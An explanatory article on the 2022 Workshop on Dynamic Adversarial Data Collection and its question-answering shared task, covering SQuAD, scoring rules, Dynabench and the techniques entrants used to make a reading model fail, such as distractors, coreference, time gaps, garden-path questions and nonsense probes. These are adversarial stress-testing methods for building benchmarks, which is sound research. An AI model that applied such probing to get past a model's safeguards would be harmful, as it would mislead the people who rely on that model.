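# The 2022 Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and Its Shared Task

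## What is dynamic adversarial data collection, and why did it get a workshop?

Dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC) is a way of gathering examples to train and test language models. A person writes an example, immediately sees a model's answer, and keeps trying until the model gets something wrong that another competent reader would get right. Researchers call this model the "model in the loop." The method took shape in natural language processing (NLP) between about 2017 and 2020, when models had begun to match people on the field's standard tests but still made mistakes that a careful reader would not. On 14 July 2022, some of its developers and critics met in Seattle for the first workshop on the subject, which included a competition, or shared task, on question answering.

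### Extractive question answering

An extractive question answering system receives a short passage and a question about it, and answers by selecting one continuous stretch of the passage, called a span. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a passage on the weather that defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". A system cannot reply yes or no, combine words from two places, or explain its answer. This format is restrictive, but it makes answers easy to mark because the correct one is always in the passage.

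SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote them for about $9 an hour, up to five per paragraph. The interface prompted them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting from the passage. No model was used in the writing, so SQuAD is "standard" data in DADC terms.

A system's span often differs from the reference answer by a word or so, and it would be harsh to count every such case as an error. So Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a word-overlap F1 score next to the share of exact matches. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall, R, is the share of the words in the reference answer that occur in the system's answer. Punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" do not count. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

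$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

where c is the number of shared words and m and n are the lengths of the two answers. If the reference is "New York" and the system returns "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/5, or 80%. If the system returns "Boston", F1 is zero. Where a question has several reference answers the best score counts, and a system's overall score is the average over all questions.

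### The collection loop

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop for extractive question answering, keeping SQuAD's format and adding a model. The loop runs as follows, including the retraining stage that other projects used.

1. An annotator reads a passage and writes a question about it.
2. The annotator highlights the span that answers the question.
3. The model in the loop receives the passage and the question, without the marked answer, and returns a span of its own.
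4. Software computes the word-overlap F1 between the two spans. Above 40% the model wins, and the annotator tries again. Otherwise the human wins.
5. Other people check the winning question. If they can answer it and agree with the marked span, it stands as a fooling question: the model got it wrong and a competent reader gets it right.
6. Researchers train a new model on the collected questions, usually mixed with standard data.
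7. The new model enters the loop and the next round begins, often on fresh passages.

Bartolo and colleagues set the 40% threshold after some initial experiments, so that an annotator could not claim to have beaten the model just because it wrote "New York City" for "New York". But a one-word answer from the model passes only if the marked span has three words or fewer. Against a five-word span it scores 1/3 and is counted as wrong, even if that word is the essential part of the answer. The result of step 4 is therefore provisional, which is why step 5 is needed.

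Unlike other uses of a model in building a dataset, dynamic adversarial data collection lets the annotator see the model's answer while writing. In adversarial filtering, used for datasets such as SWAG and HellaSWAG, a model removes easy examples after they have been produced. An annotator who sees the model's answers can probe it, notice that it fails on a certain kind of paraphrase, and deliberately target that weakness. Bartolo and colleagues note in a footnote that ordinary SQuAD collection is the limiting case of this method, with a model that always answers wrongly, so every question is accepted.

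### The trouble with fixed test sets

Researchers had usually measured progress by scoring and ranking successive models on a static test set, a fixed set of questions. By 2020 these sets were quickly becoming too easy for new models. *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), a post from Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, put the time from a test set's release to human-level scores at about 18 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years for ImageNet, an image collection, and about one year for GLUE, a group of language tasks.

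A model also passed the human score on SQuAD. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's language model of that name, reports a test-set F1 of 91.2 for people and 91.8 for a single BERT model with extra training on trivia questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues first measured human performance on SQuAD, they took the second of several crowdworkers' answers to each question and scored it against the others. Most mismatches arose because workers included more or fewer words in the same answer, as when one marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". A model that beats people on this measure is very good at marking the same spans as crowdworkers, but that is weak evidence that it reads better than they do.

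Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave direct evidence that high scores could rest on shallow cues. They added one distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages, and the average F1 across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For example, one passage says that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model answered Elway. After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Dean.

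People's scores also fell, by 13.1 points, but that test picked the worst of up to five versions of each passage, which gave people several chances to make an ordinary mistake. With one randomly chosen distractor per passage, people lost only 3.4 points. All sixteen models predate BERT, so the experiment cannot show that the systems of 2020 had the same weakness. It did show that a model could get a good average score by matching words and entity types.

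Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, collect many similar later results in which a changed character, a superficial syntactic pattern or a small inconsistency was enough to make a model fail. They conclude that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance on a fixed sample, because systems meet the worst case when they deal with people in the real world. That conclusion is open to doubt even if the evidence is sound, since average performance is what matters for many uses. Kiela and colleagues partly concede this by recommending tests on both average-case and worst-case data.

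### From Mechanical Turker Descent to Dynabench

Bartolo and colleagues find a first hint of the idea in a 2013 paper. It became a procedure in *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017), which taught software agents to act in text adventure games. The paper introduced Mechanical Turker Descent, an algorithm that collected the training language through a game played over several rounds. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied a similar cycle to detecting offensive messages. People tried to get abuse past a classifier, and the researchers retrained it on whatever got through, which made it harder to break. The attacks contained less profanity than existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and world knowledge.

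Most later work copied the version in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each crowdworker received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would mislabel. One passage reported the assassination of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García. A worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him, which follows from the passage, but the model labeled it as neither. The worker guessed that the unfamiliar phrase caused the error. Two other people checked each example that the model mislabeled, and a third broke ties.

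Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a stronger model. Untrained workers could still fool the later models, but it was harder. The share of examples that were confirmed model errors fell from 18.33% in the first round to 8.07% in the second, and was 8.60% in the third, which used more varied passages. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

After training on standard data alone, RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 92.6% on the standard inference test set SNLI, but 47.6% on the test set from the first adversarial round and below 26% on those from the other two. Guessing would give about 33%. The scores on rounds two and three are low largely because those test sets consist of examples that had fooled RoBERTa models. The first-round score is a fairer measure because people wrote those examples to fool BERT.

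Nie and colleagues wanted to replace the static target with a "moving post" by collecting another round of data whenever models caught up. Their protocol still serves as a starting point. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) replaces the human writers with software that searches for a model's recurring failures, groups them, and learns which groups are most useful for retraining.

*Beat the AI* applied the loop to question answering. Bartolo and colleagues ran three separate collections of 12,000 questions each, rather than retraining one model from round to round. The first was against BiDAF, a reading model from before BERT, the second against BERT, and the third against RoBERTa. Workers earned $2.00 for a task of up to five questions, and beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. To do so, they moved away from the wording of the passage. The longest run of words a question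 shared with its passage averaged three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Models trained on the collected questions improved on questions of this type.

Other crowdworkers who answered the test questions also did worse on those written against the stronger model, with an F1 of 78.5 on the set written against BiDAF and 73.7 on the set written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models push annotators towards harder questions. That seems right, but harder questions are also more likely to be muddled, and the lower score could reflect either.

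On 24 September 2020, Facebook AI launched Dynabench, a website that brought the pieces together for four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Annotators saw the model's probabilities and could inspect which words had influenced its decision. *Beat the AI* supplied the first round of question-answering data, and the second round used a RoBERTa model in the loop, trained on that data plus SQuAD. The launch post compared static tests to exams that students can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam. It also promised a process that "cannot saturate".

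The paper that followed in 2021 reported a validated model error rate for each task, which is the share of all submitted examples on which human checkers confirmed that the model was wrong. The rate was 33.74% over 36,406 examples for question answering, 43.90% over 41,255 for hate speech, and 33.24% over 170,294 for inference. The inference rate is puzzling because Nie and colleagues had reported 9.52% over the three rounds that make up nearly all of the same examples. Either the two rates were calculated differently or one of them is wrong.

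Kiela and colleagues were more cautious than the launch post. They granted that annotators might fixate on one model's quirks, that nobody can put a future model in the loop, and that the data's value was less clear for training than for evaluation. The data also cost more, at close to $1.00 per example for Adversarial NLI against roughly $0.50 for SNLI, and they called the extra expense a "research bet". By February 2022, when the workshop's organisers were soliciting papers, researchers had tried the method on all four of Dynabench's tasks. The DADC Workshop's *Call for Papers* credited it with richer training sets, fewer artefacts and a more realistic evaluation setting. But the doubts from 2021 remained, and two of the workshop's papers tested some of them.

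### The workshop in Seattle

The workshop took place at the Hyatt Regency in Seattle, alongside NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It had six general chairs: Max Bartolo of University College London, Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford, Pedro Rodriguez of Facebook's research lab FAIR, Katerina Margatina of Sheffield, Tristan Thrush of the AI company Hugging Face and Robin Jia of the University of Southern California. Pontus Stenetorp, Adina Williams and Douwe Kiela advised them. Six of the nine had co-written the Dynabench paper, so the organizers were largely proponents of the method inviting others to take part.

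In the preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), the organisers name three themes they thought researchers had neglected. The first is how to give people an incentive to find a model's weaknesses creatively. The second is how people and machines can cooperate to produce the most useful data, which extends the method beyond attacking a model, since the model can also help the writer. The third is how interaction between people and machines can improve performance, both on the usual metrics and on robustness and fairness. The shared task had three tracks, one each for better annotators, better training data and better models.

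Five invited talks took up much of the day. Anna Rogers of the University of Copenhagen surveyed question-answering datasets and presented a taxonomy of the skills they target and the ways a question can be unanswerable. Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland spoke about getting expert writers to produce adversarial trivia questions and fact-checking claims, using a retrieval system that shows them varied information and reduces their frustration. Sam Bowman of New York University argued that adversarially collected test sets do not work as static benchmarks, but said the method can be useful for training and head-to-head comparison. Lora Aroyo of Google called for judging data as rigorously as engineers judge software. Sherry Tongshuang Wu of Carnegie Mellon discussed the ways a model can help people alter existing texts to test a system.

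All five then joined Kiela and Swabha Swayamdipta for an hour's panel on the future of data collection, which Williams moderated. According to the workshop's website, the organisers had planned a "diverse and controversial" panel, and Bowman and Kiela represented opposing views. The programme also included MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests for machine-learning hardware. MLCommons took over the development of Dynabench from Facebook, and reported that the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and had produced more than 500,000 examples.

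The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) contain eight papers, two of them by entrants in the shared task. Venelin Kovatchev and eleven co-authors describe how their team, the longhorns, planned linguistically informed attacks on the question-answering model. Damian Romero Diaz, Magdalena Anioł and John Culnan report on their own work as annotators, including its cost and their confidence.

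Two other papers examine the effects of the method. Margaret Li and Julian Michael, who won the best paper award, found that inference models trained only on adversarial data were overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs, and that adding standard data reduced this. Jason Phang, Angelica Chen, William Huang and Bowman built adversarial test sets using 18 different models as adversaries, and found that the choice of adversary changed how the tested models ranked.

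The other four papers are less directly about collecting data with a model in the loop. Sudeshna Das and Jiaul Paik attacked systems that pick out names in text and found them too dependent on capital letters. Yifan Ding, Nicholas Botzer and Tim Weninger had annotators check links between names and database entries after the fact, and the annotators approved the models' links at least as often as the official answers. Ruixiang Cui, Daniel Hershcovich and Anders Søgaard traced model errors in several languages to quantifiers, words such as "most" and "few". Siddhartha Datta, Konrad Kollnig and Nigel Shadbolt presented GreaseVision, a tool that lets people mark harmful elements in recordings of their own screens and cover them up. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists no later volume for the workshop.

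## How did the shared task work, and what was published of its results?

The shared task was a competition in which teams wrote questions to fool a model on Dynabench, and the organisers planned to test training data and new models on those same questions. The organisers set out the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) and answered entrants' queries on a public mailing list, where Max Bartolo, lead author of *Beat the AI*, wrote most of the replies. According to the DADC Workshop's *DADC Shared Task Registration*, teams could enter one or more of the three tracks, though the organisers encouraged them to enter all three. The DADC Workshop's *Call for Participation* (2022) also offered an overall category for the best performance across the tracks.

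### Track 1: better annotators

Each team submitted 100 questions with answers from a single official Dynabench account, and any beyond the first 100 did not count. Teams wrote their questions against the best question-answering model on Dynabench at the time, which the organisers kept in place from the practice period to the end of the contest. Teams could practise against it as often as they liked, using other accounts or the site's sandbox mode. The contest used new passages, and teams could not use the sandbox on any passage they wrote official questions about.

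Before his team, the longhorns, took part, Kovatchev (2022) asked in *Questions about the DADC shared task* how submission worked. Bartolo replied that teams could not retract questions and that every question submitted from the official account would count. In the ordinary collection loop, an annotator who fails to fool the model tries again. Track 1 teams could also try again, but each attempt used up one of their 100 questions, so it helped to predict the model's answer before submitting.

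Dynabench chose passages at random for each team. Annotators could skip any they did not like and ask as many questions about a passage as they wished. Bartolo thought there would be a "sweet spot" in the number of questions, because annotators learn something from each question about how the model handles the passage, but each further question is harder to invent.

In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report that they sometimes skipped texts that were too simple, covered a very well-known subject, or offered no competing names that could distract the model. A team's error rate in Track 1 therefore measures how often the model failed on the questions and passages that team chose, not how often it fails on all the passages Dynabench supplied. Teams' error rates were also based on different texts.

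When the contest closed, an expert validator was to check the submissions against these rules:

- The question has only one valid answer in the passage.
- The marked answer is the shortest span that answers the question correctly.
- The answer is a span of the passage, and the question does not call for a yes or no.
- A reader can answer from the passage with common sense, such as knowing that the sky is blue, and without expert knowledge.
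- The question is about the content of the passage and not its structure. "What is the third word in the passage?" breaks this rule.
- A team's fooling questions on the same passage all have different answers, which keeps out duplicates and near-duplicates.

Bartolo told Kovatchev that a shorter test was whether a person reading the question would select the same answer as its author. He also confirmed that a question could require several steps, such as finding the father of someone's father, as long as the answer was one continuous span.

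The shortest-span rule prevents an annotator from winning the automatic verdict against a correct model just by marking a long span around a short answer. The rule about different answers similarly keeps a team from collecting several points for one weakness in a passage.

Annotators also had to write an explanation for each question that fooled the model, but not for other questions. The organisers added to this requirement after the contest started. On 30 April, two days before the start, Romero (2022) reported in *Task 1 false positives* that the software sometimes credited the model with answers that were plainly wrong. He wrote again on 5 May after his team, Fireworks, found two more cases. Bartolo agreed that the examples fooled the model and asked the team to begin the explanation for such questions with the word MODELFOOLED. He promised to update the instructions the next day and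 to look into changing the overlap threshold. Teams that had already submitted such questions did not have this way of flagging them at the time, and they could not withdraw the questions and start again.

### How the organisers scored Track 1

The team with the highest validated model error rate (vMER) won. The organisers named this measure in the rules without writing out a formula, but the other rules allow a reconstruction:

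$$\text{MER} = \frac{F}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{vMER} = \frac{F - R + M}{N}$$

N is the number of official questions a team submitted, which is 100 for a full entry. F is the number that the software counted as fooling the model, and R is the number of those that the validator rejected. M is the number that the software counted as failing to fool the model but the team flagged as MODELFOOLED and the validator accepted. The M term is an inference, since the flag would have had no obvious purpose if accepted cases did not count. With this term, a team's validated rate could in principle be higher than its unvalidated one.

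"The error rate after validation" could mean the rate among all submitted questions or among valid ones only, but three pieces of evidence point to all submitted questions. Kiela and colleagues had used that denominator for the validated rate in the Dynabench paper. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), which reports on a similar collection of questions about images, also gives the percentage of submitted questions that fooled the model, both as annotators claimed and after validation. Bartolo's reply that every submitted question counts would make little sense if invalid ones were dropped from the calculation. Together, these make N = 100 much more likely, although none of them is a statement by the organisers of how they computed vMER in 2022.

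The choice of denominator could change the winner. Suppose team A fools the model with 60 of its 100 questions and the validator rejects 20 of those 60, while team B fools it with 45 of 100 and has two of those rejected. Over all submitted questions, B wins with 43% to A's 40%. Over valid questions only, A wins with 40 of 80 (50%) to B's 43 of 98 (about 44%). Counting all submitted questions is the better rule for a contest, because rejecting a question that failed to fool the model does not raise the team's score.

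Even so, an invalid question scored the same as a valid one that the model answered correctly, since neither added a point. A team with no better idea for a passage could submit a doubtful question, hoping that the validator would accept it, and lose only the place it used up.

A hundred questions is also a small sample for ranking teams. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error on 100 independent questions is

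$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five percentage points. Two equally skilled teams with that true rate would finish seven or more points apart about one time in three. Questions on the same passage are not really independent, so the actual uncertainty was probably larger. Only a wide margin in Track 1 would have been good evidence that one team's approach was better than another's.

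### Track 2: better training data

Teams in Track 2 competed to produce the best training data, whereas in most competitions they train on the same data and try to build the best model. Each team submitted 10,000 training examples in SQuAD's file format, and the organisers trained the same kind of model on each submission. The examples could come from existing datasets, experts, crowdworkers or software that generates questions, in any mixture. The organisers supplied links to datasets, question generators and other tools.

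The limit of 10,000 examples is less than a tenth of the size of SQuAD, so teams could not win by collecting more data than anyone else and had to choose which examples to include. A team could, for instance, have compared questions written to fool a model with a mixture that included standard data, and submitted whichever worked better.

For each submission, the organisers planned to train five copies of ELECTRA-Large, a language model of the same general family as BERT, using the default training settings in Hugging Face's software. Each copy would have a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The organisers did not disclose the seeds beforehand. Changing only the seed can noticeably change a model's score, so a single run would have been an unreliable way to compare teams.

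The organisers would then measure each model's word-overlap F1 on questions from Track 1. A team's official result was "the median score of the best 3 performing models" out of the five. Put the five scores in order, from highest to lowest:

$$s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3 \ge s_4 \ge s_5$$

The best three scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃, and their median is s₂. The official result is therefore the second-highest of the five scores, and the three lowest do not affect it.

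Using the second-highest score of five models protects a team against failed training runs, which was probably the intention. Three of the five could fail without changing the result. The rule also stops one lucky run from deciding the contest, because the highest score does not count. But the result tends to be higher than a typical run's score. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the second-highest of five is on average about half a standard deviation above the mean.

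The rule favours data that gives erratic results, because a team gains more from it when its models' scores are more spread out. Suppose one team's five models score 46, 46, 45, 45 and 44, and another's score 49, 48, 41, 38 and 35. The first team has the better average, 45.2 against 42.2, and the better median, but the second team wins Track 2 by 48 to 46. A single model trained on the winning data would, on average, be worse than one trained on the losing data. The plain median of all five scores would have avoided this bias and given nearly as much protection against failed runs.

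The organisers planned to divide the Track 1 questions into a validation set, for choosing which saved version of each model to use, and a test set, for scoring it. They did not specify which set would determine the "best 3". If they used test scores, the median is the second-highest of the five test scores, as above. If they used validation scores, the three selected models might not have the three highest test scores, and their median could be the second-, third- or fourth-highest. This would reduce the upward bias, and it would be the sounder method because the test scores would play no part in the selection.

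### Track 3: better models

Much less is on record about Track 3. The organisers announced it in the first call as a track for "better models", with the same 3 June deadline as Track 2, and repeated this in the DADC Workshop's *Second Call for Participation* (2022). They stated in the rules that the Track 1 questions would form part of the evaluation set for Tracks 2 and 3. But they gave no instructions for Track 3 alongside those for Tracks 1 and 2, so it is unclear whether entrants could use any model and any training data, how large a model could be, and whether F1 would decide the winner.

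In his reply to Kovatchev, Bartolo wrote that the evaluation set would be the same "for all models trained on the track 2 data". This could mean that Track 3 entrants were to build models using data from Track 2, but it could just as well refer only to the ELECTRA models that the organisers trained themselves. The revised timetable has no deadline for Track 3. The organisers may have dropped the track, but no surviving announcement confirms it.

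### How the tracks fed one another

Track 2 tested models on a pool of questions from Track 1. Bartolo told Kovatchev that the pool would contain the questions from all teams and that every model would face the same set. A team that entered both tracks would therefore be tested partly on its own questions.

Teams preparing training data could not see the test questions. Bartolo told them they would have to work "blind" and suggested developing on a combination of two public sets, the SQuAD development set and the one from AdversarialQA, which is the published form of the *Beat the AI* questions. He thought this combination would "probably be most representative" of the questions that Track 1 would produce. The advice was sensible given what was available, but the match was bound to be loose because crowdworkers had written both public sets, whereas the Track 1 questions came from teams that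 had studied the model in advance. At least one of those teams included professional linguists.

To guard against leaks, the organisers promised to release the test passages by the start of the Track 1 contest, barred teams from including those passages in their training data, and said they would remove any examples that overlapped significantly. A team that entered both tracks therefore could not train on its own 100 test questions, but it could still write similar questions about other passages, which gave it some advantage over a team that entered Track 2 alone. That advantage would be larger if fewer teams contributed to the pool, since a team's own questions would be half of a two-team pool but only a tenth of a ten-team one.

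Track 2 scores would also have been less precise if fewer teams wrote questions, and the organisers did not publish the number of teams. If only the three teams that later gave talks had written questions, there would have been at most 300 before the validator rejected any, and the organisers would have had to split those in two. With 150 test questions, the standard error of an average F1 score could be as high as four points. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels part of that error, but small differences between teams would still have meant little.

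It is also unclear whether the pool kept valid questions that the model had answered correctly, because the organisers said only that they would use the dataset "after validation and cleaning". Keeping only the questions that fooled the model would make the pool much harder. It would also bias any comparison between models, since every question would be one that this particular model had failed.

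### What the organisers published

The organisers moved most of the dates as the contest went on. The first call and the final rules compare as follows.

| Stage | First call | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team registration closes | 25 April | 22 May |
| Track 1 question writing | 2–15 May | 2–22 May |
| Track 2 entries due | 3 June | 13 June |
| Track 3 entries due | 3 June | no date given |
| Papers by entrants due | 10 June | 13 June |
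| Final versions of papers due | 24 June | 27 June |
| Results announced | 17 June | 14 July |

The change in the last row meant that teams had to finish their papers more than two weeks before the organisers announced the results, instead of a week after as originally planned. The longhorns' abstract in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* therefore reports that the team "finished first (pending validation)" in Track 1, with a model error rate (MER) of 62%. The expert validator had not yet finished, so this is not the vMER that decided the track.

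Three teams, Fireworks, Longhorns and Supersamplers, gave talks at the workshop. The final schedule in the DADC Workshop's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) lists ten minutes for each, after an introduction by Bartolo. This does not establish that each team won a track, though the organisers' own documents partly suggest it. Bartolo told Romero (2022) in April that the winners of each track would give a short presentation, and the DADC Workshop's printed programme has a single 20-minute slot for "Shared Task Winners' Presentations".

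But the organisers later widened the invitation. In July, Romero (2022), in *Accepted papers*, asked whether teams with accepted papers should prepare anything, and the organisers invited all such teams to give a seven-minute talk and take three minutes of questions. Fireworks and the longhorns both had accepted papers, so their talks are not evidence that they won anything. Supersamplers had no paper in the proceedings, and the organisers did not publish why it presented, who its members were or which tracks it had entered.

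Both shared-task papers in the proceedings are about Track 1. The volume has no overview paper, where shared-task organisers normally describe the entries and print the final scores. The workshop's pages on the shared task also omit the validated error rates, any ranking for Track 2 or Track 3, and the winner of the overall category. The organisers scheduled the announcement of the results for the workshop, so attendees may well have heard them, but no written record of them has been found.

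No public copy of the Track 1 questions or the Track 2 training sets has turned up either, although one may exist on a data-hosting site under a name that does not mention the workshop. Entrants in Track 1 had agreed that the organisers could release their questions. Pedro Rodriguez, one of the workshop's chairs, explained the release plan when replying to Romero (2022) in *Licensing questions for Track 2*. If a team's data carried no earlier obligations, the organisers wanted to publish it under CC-BY-SA, which lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source and share their own version on the same terms. If the data already had another licence, they would host it or link to it as far as that licence allowed. They also hoped teams would release their code.

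The gap in the published record is a greater loss for Track 2 than for Track 1. Two Track 1 teams at least described their methods and showed some of their questions. Track 2 would have compared different mixtures of training data using the same model, number of examples and test, but there is no published evidence of which mixtures the teams submitted or how they scored.

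## How did entrants make the model fail?

Two Track 1 teams published accounts of how they fooled the model. The longhorns listed linguistic and reasoning phenomena that might trouble a reading system, tested them on the model in small pilots, and then chose the attacks for their 100 official questions. Kovatchev and colleagues report that 62 of the 100 counted as fooling the model before validation.

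The other team, Fireworks, had three annotators with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and NLP. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) list the strategies they came to favour. The two accounts agree on much but seem to contradict each other on whether distractors work.

### The model they had to beat

Romero Diaz and colleagues identify the model they faced as the question-answering model from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes several versions of the model, and it is unclear which one Dynabench used during the contest. The version that did best against people trying to fool it was a RoBERTa model trained first on 314,811 machine-generated questions about SQuAD passages, then on SQuAD itself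 and the *Beat the AI* questions.

The model had already been trained on thousands of questions that people wrote to make earlier models fail. Models trained only on SQuAD struggled to tell a person's profession from their nationality, or to handle a negation in a question. Adversarial training data helped with both, so entrants in 2022 could not count on such simple tricks.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also measured how often ordinary crowdworkers could fool the model. They assigned each worker at random to one of four versions, without revealing which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each one that fooled the model and passed an expert's check. No worker could write more than 50 questions. The researchers then calculated an error rate for each worker and averaged the rates, so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result:

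$$\text{mvMER} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i}{q_i}$$

Here n is the number of workers, e is the number of worker i's confirmed model errors, and q is the number of questions they wrote. The result was 8.8% for the best version and 17.6% for a version that was not trained on the software's questions.

The longhorns' 62% is about seven times the crowdworkers' 8.8%. Validation cannot explain most of that gap, because the validator would have had to reject 53 of the longhorns' 62 questions to bring their rate down to 9%. Preparation is a likelier explanation, since the longhorns had studied the model beforehand and the crowdworkers had a short introduction to the interface. The passages also differed. The crowdworkers' passages came from SQuAD, which the model had trained on, while the contest used new ones, and the longhorns could skip any that looked unpromising.

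Fireworks is a fairer comparison, since it faced the same model under the same rules. The software credited Fireworks with 47 successes, but the team attributed two of them to its own mistakes in marking the answer. The 15-point gap between the teams is about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. Fireworks also thought the model was wrong on ten questions where the software had counted its answer as correct. If the validator agreed, and the longhorns had no such cases, the gap would shrink to about seven points. It is therefore hard to say how much the longhorns gained from planning their attacks systematically.

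### Probing with nonsense questions

*Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes an earlier project in which people wrote questions to trick a live system, using an interface that showed them interpretations of its predictions. One aim was for human creativity to uncover tactics that automatic methods could later copy. The longhorns had a similar aim, but they wanted to understand how the model behaved before they wrote any examples that counted.

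A sensible question is a poor tool for this. If the model answers it correctly, the answer could come from reading the passage or from a shortcut that happens to lead to the same place. The longhorns therefore asked the model nonsense questions as well. A nonsense question has no correct answer, so whatever the model returns must come from some other habit. These probes exposed two shortcuts:

- **Similarity.** The model picked text that resembled the question.
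- **Answer type.** The model returned any answer of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question.

A passage that Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues print for another purpose shows how such a probe works. It is about the Master, a character in the television series *Doctor Who*. Derek Jacobi reintroduced the character in a 2007 episode, John Simm then took over the role, and Michelle Gomez later played a female version. The researchers' software generated a faulty question about this passage: "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" Simm played the Master, not the Doctor, so nobody replaced him as the Doctor. A careful reader would object to the question, but an extractive model trained on data like SQuAD, where every question has an answer, must still return a span. If it relies on answer type, it will return an actor's name, and if it relies on similarity, it will take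 its answer from the sentence that mentions both Simm and the Tenth Doctor.

The probes are only limited evidence for the two shortcuts, because a model that has to answer a meaningless question can do little better than guess something of the right type. A person who had to choose a span could do little better either. The model might read more carefully when the question makes sense, so the shortcuts are best treated as hypotheses. The longhorns could test them by writing sensible questions on which the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

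The hypotheses suggest how to write such questions. An annotator can defeat the similarity shortcut by wording the question so that it looks unlike the sentence with the answer, and preferably like some other sentence. Asking for a kind of thing that appears several times in the passage defeats the answer-type shortcut. The question has to defeat both, because the model can reach the right answer through either one.

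Track 1 entrants could not add a distracting sentence to the passage, as Jia and Liang had done, so they had to find distractors already in the text. This is why the longhorns team sometimes skipped passages with no competing names.

### Four of the longhorns' questions

One of the longhorns' questions, about a debris belt (a ring of rock and dust that orbits a star), combined a number with a distractor, a wrong candidate that looks like a possible answer. Numbers suit this attack because it is hard to tell from a number alone what it measures. A passage about a planetary system may give several distances and sizes within a few lines, so knowing that the answer is a number does not help the model choose among them. The model has to use the structure of the sentence to work out which figure belongs to which object. If it takes the figure nearest to a familiar word, it can easily attach that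 figure to the wrong object.

Another question was about where the Grand Ole Opry, the country-music show from Nashville, was held in 1935. The Opry moved into the Hillsboro Theatre in 1934 and left it for the Dixie Tabernacle in 1936. A history that lists only the moves doesn't mention 1935, so a reader has to infer that the show was still at the Hillsboro that year. People do this without noticing. A model that searches for text resembling the question won't find 1935, and every venue in the passage is the right type of answer.

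A question about the founders of Hogwarts, the school in the *Harry Potter* books, relied on coreference, the use of different expressions for the same person or thing. The school had four founders, and a writer will usually name them once and afterwards use phrases such as "he", "the founders" or "the other three". The fact that distinguishes one founder may then sit beside a pronoun, some distance from the name the model has to return. The model must connect the fact to that name rather than to any of the other three founders named in the passage.

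The longhorns also used a garden-path question about Holly. A garden-path sentence leads the reader to an interpretation that later words rule out. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime," an example from research on sentence processing, most readers first assume that the chef hired somebody, and only "worked" shows that somebody hired the chef. In an attack, the annotator writes a question with this structure, and a model that keeps the first interpretation answers the wrong question.

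These attacks differ in how often a passage allows them. Distractors are the easiest to use, since a passage needs only two people, places or figures that could answer the same question. The longhorns rated distractors among their best attacks. Coreference is also common, especially in stories about several people. A question about time needs a sequence of dated events with a gap between them. Garden paths are the hardest to use, because the annotator needs words that have two grammatical roles and a passage in which both interpretations of the question make sense.

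A garden path is also riskier under the contest's rules, because it has to mislead the model but not the validator, and garden paths mislead people too. Distractors and gaps in time seldom confuse a person who can reread the passage, so they are better suited to a contest in which every official question counted. They are also easier to find.

Kovatchev and colleagues published no table of how often each kind of attack succeeded, and their pilots were small. Many of their questions also combined several difficulties, as the one about the debris belt did, so the result alone doesn't show whether the distractor or the number caused the failure. The longhorns' ranking of attacks is a judgment rather than a measurement, though it deserves some weight because the team was experienced and had watched the model closely.

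### What Fireworks found

Fireworks also began with practice runs. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend them because they let annotators form hypotheses about the model, for instance that it is weak at recognising names or resolving coreference. They also kept a rough record of what worked, and recommend five strategies:

1. Exploit what a question implies but does not state, for instance by asking for a full answer.
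2. Change the register, for example by asking a question the way a five-year-old would.
3. Ask something that requires an understanding of the whole paragraph.
4. Ask something that requires common sense, such as the causes and effects of events.
5. Ask about things that appear several times in the paragraph, or of which it contains several examples.

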